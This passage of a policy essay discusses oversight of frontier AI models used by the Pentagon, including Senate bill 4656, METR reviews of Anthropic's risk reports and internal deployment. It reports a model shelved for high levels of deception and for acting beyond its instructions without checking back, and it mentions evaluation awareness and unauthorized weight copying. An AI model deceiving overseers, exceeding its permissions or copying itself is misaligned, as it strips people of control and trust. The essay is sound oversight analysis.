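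A skeptic could reply that soldiers care about what a system does, whatever the reason, and that ordinary tests can count unauthorized actions. That is a good argument for testing behavior, and OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra shows how useful such tests can be. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown what the company considered high levels of deception. The model was also willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

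No defense act required OpenAI to run those evaluations or act on the results. If the company had released the model, Hegseth's strategy memo would have called for the Pentagon to deploy it within 30 days.

But behavioral tests may not be enough when a model can recognize them or hide its actions. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore combines several arguments: its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely, and its safeguards would probably limit much of the harm. The report also lists ways Anthropic could be wrong, including that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

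Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was indeed low as of July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

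That reassurance is weak because it diminishes with each more capable model. The review was also relatively lightweight, and Anthropic had the right to veto it, though the company made no redactions. In May, METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low.

The table compares what developers and evaluators now examine with the closest rule that applies to the Pentagon's commercial models.

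| Question | Closest military rule |
|---|---|
| Does the model have dangerous abilities that its users don't need? | None specific; the section 1533 team could add one |
| Does it behave differently when it recognizes a test? | None specific |
| Does it stay within its permissions? | "Governable" principle, which calls for a way to switch off a system that misbehaves |
| Does it report its own actions accurately? | "Traceable" principle, which calls for methods and data that people can audit |
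| Could it do harm inside the developer without anyone noticing? | Section 1513, which covers security against threats such as theft and tampering |

The steering committee under section 1535 could fill some of these gaps with its policy on evaluating advanced AI, which is due to Congress in January 2027.

### Before the sale

Most duties in the defense acts bind the Pentagon as a buyer, so they start to apply when it acquires a model. By then, the developer may have used the model internally for months, perhaps to write code for its own security systems.

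Developers and evaluators take the risks of internal use seriously. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its August risk report, Anthropic argues that some kinds of misalignment are more likely to cause a catastrophe through use inside the company than through customers' use. If that is right, a rule that applies only once a model is sold misses the more dangerous period. GPT-6.1 Astra never went on sale, so a purchasing rule might never have covered it.

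Companies' own commitments leave gaps here too. Calvin also pointed out that Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a weaker supplement to its main safety policy, has no binding provisions on internal deployment. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

The Pentagon has a legitimate interest in problems that could affect the models it buys, and it can ask about them by contract, an approach Section 1513 already follows for security. This is compatible with the best defense of the present law, which is that the Pentagon should not regulate civilian companies. A military department would be a poor choice to supervise how a private firm trains models for hospitals and schools, and a general law on frontier developers would also cover companies that don't want military contracts.

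### Small teams and experiments

The 500-user threshold in section 1533 suits a chatbot, where each user accounts for a limited amount of activity, but it is a poor measure for agents. Twenty officers running 50 agents each would have 1,000 agents at work on a system with only 20 users.

The exemption for research and testing rests on the assumption that serious harm begins with operational use. The incidents of 2026 are strong evidence against that assumption because they happened during tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. Basumallik and colleagues argue that the act's exclusions may cover the Pentagon's most advanced AI work, where the stakes could be highest and monitoring hardest.

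Formally assessing every experiment would waste testers' time. Basing checks on what a system can do would work better. The Pentagon could require a short safety check for any AI system that can reach the internet, change files on an operational network or recommend a target, however few people use it. A prototype that sorts old photographs on an isolated laptop could still go ahead without a check.

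### Secrecy

Military secrecy makes outside review harder, and commercial secrecy now adds to the difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in assessing how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

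In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the White House was also working with companies on secret safety measures for frontier models. Lawmakers called the administration's AI strategy "ad-hoc".

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a public list of the prompts that fool a military model would help an enemy more than it would help voters. METR has found a reasonable compromise, which is to tell readers whether a company redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the hidden material. The Pentagon could do the same in unclassified summaries of its AI tests. Readers would still have to trust the testers, but they would know how much the findings relied on evidence they could not see.

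### Senate bill 4656

Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced Senate bill 4656, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), on June 2. It contains the list of "high-consequence" uses described earlier, but its section on vendors addresses the gaps for frontier models most directly. Companies that supply such models to the Pentagon would have to report "materially concerning model behavior" that they had not already disclosed. The bill's examples include:

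- deceptive behavior and evasion of safeguards;
- unauthorized autonomous action;
- materially increased capability for cyberattacks;
- capabilities related to chemical or biological weapons;
- automated research toward more powerful AI.

This is much closer to what METR and OpenAI look for than anything in section 1533. A company would have to report such behavior within seven days of discovering it, or within 72 hours if a model had tried to copy its own weights without authorization.

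The duty would cover any model the contractor develops, trains or hosts, apparently including those the Pentagon doesn't use. OpenAI agreed in May to supply AI for classified military networks. If the bill had been in force and the secretary had classed OpenAI's models as frontier models, the company would probably have had to report the deception in GPT-6.1 Astra, even though it never released the model. The government would therefore learn about problems inside a developer through an ordinary contract clause.

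The secretary decides which models count as frontier models, so the incident-reporting clause would cover nothing if the secretary designated none. Reports would go to the under secretary for research and engineering, who is also responsible for speeding up AI adoption. The secretary would have to notify Congress of an incident within seven days, but the reporting section doesn't require anyone to stop using the model. A reporting duty may also discourage companies from looking for problems, since a developer that tests less has less to report. In a small drafting error, the deadline for notifying Congress refers to reports under subsection (b), which is about guidance, instead of the vendors' reports under subsection (c).

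The bill would also require an official at least as senior as an under secretary, or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to approve each high-consequence use in writing before operational deployment. The Pentagon would first need to complete realistic tests, including under adversarial conditions "where feasible". It would then normally give Congress 15 days' notice, with a summary of the tests, before first deploying a category of such uses.

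The Senate referred the bill to its Armed Services Committee, and there is no sign that it advanced as a separate bill. It would also ban most autonomous weapons outside local defense, which probably made it hard to pass in full. Some of its ideas appear in other legislation. The bipartisan bill from Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks has the same reporting deadlines for vendors, and the committee included a repository of AI failures in its fiscal 2027 draft. It is unconfirmed whether the December 8 compromise requires vendors to report concerning behavior. Bill 4656 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

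### What developers could borrow from the military

Frontier developers have nothing quite like DOT&E, which is independent of program offices by law. METR can work inside Anthropic only with the company's consent. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also thinks METR would fail the independence standards for accountants, because some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. METR discloses those ties.

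Companies have started to address some of these concerns. On November 16, OpenAI announced its first embedded assessments, by METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out cooling-off periods and protocols for resolving disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and publishing results. This is progress, but OpenAI could still change its own program.

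Only a law can give an evaluator access that the company can't withdraw. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks. Congress could create a similar office for frontier models, run by people with METR's skills. However, Hegseth removed most of DOT&E's staff without changing the law that created the office, which shows that legal independence is not enough. A new office would also need protected funding, perhaps from a fee on developers.

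The military practice of testing against realistic adversaries would be easier to apply to frontier models. Developers already attack their own models in red-team exercises, but a military operational test covers the whole system, including its users. A comparable test of a frontier model might give skilled hackers two weeks to get past its safeguards, its monitoring software and the staff on duty. Government testers could contribute classified knowledge of how foreign hackers work, perhaps through CAISI's existing task force.

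More realistic tests also need better containment. The UK institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, which was then standard in its cyber tests but no longer is. Military testers have long faced the same trade-off when firing real missiles, so they use closed ranges.

It is less clear how well sign-off before fielding would transfer to frontier models. OpenAI's refusal to release GPT-6.1 Astra was a kind of sign-off, but the company was judging its own product by its own standard. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for an earlier check, in which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The company admits that it will be hard to make these documents as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. An outside official who had to approve them would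 face the same difficulty and would know less about the model.

There is little evidence that the military's senior review under Directive 3000.09 works, since the last clear public count of weapons that had gone through it was zero. METR thinks periodic assessments of a whole company look more promising than checks on one model at release. An official might therefore do more good by reviewing a developer's safeguards every six months, with the power to stop internal deployments as well as public releases.

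Reports to Congress may be the simplest military practice to apply to frontier models. Anthropic redacted evidence because it could help competitors, but congressional committees that already handle weapons secrets could receive it in confidence. Developers could send them an unredacted risk report each year and notify them of serious incidents within days. The committees would need staff who could understand the evidence and ask for more when a report was vague. Otherwise, these reports could end up like many of the Pentagon's, which may be late and whose contents are unknown outside the committees.
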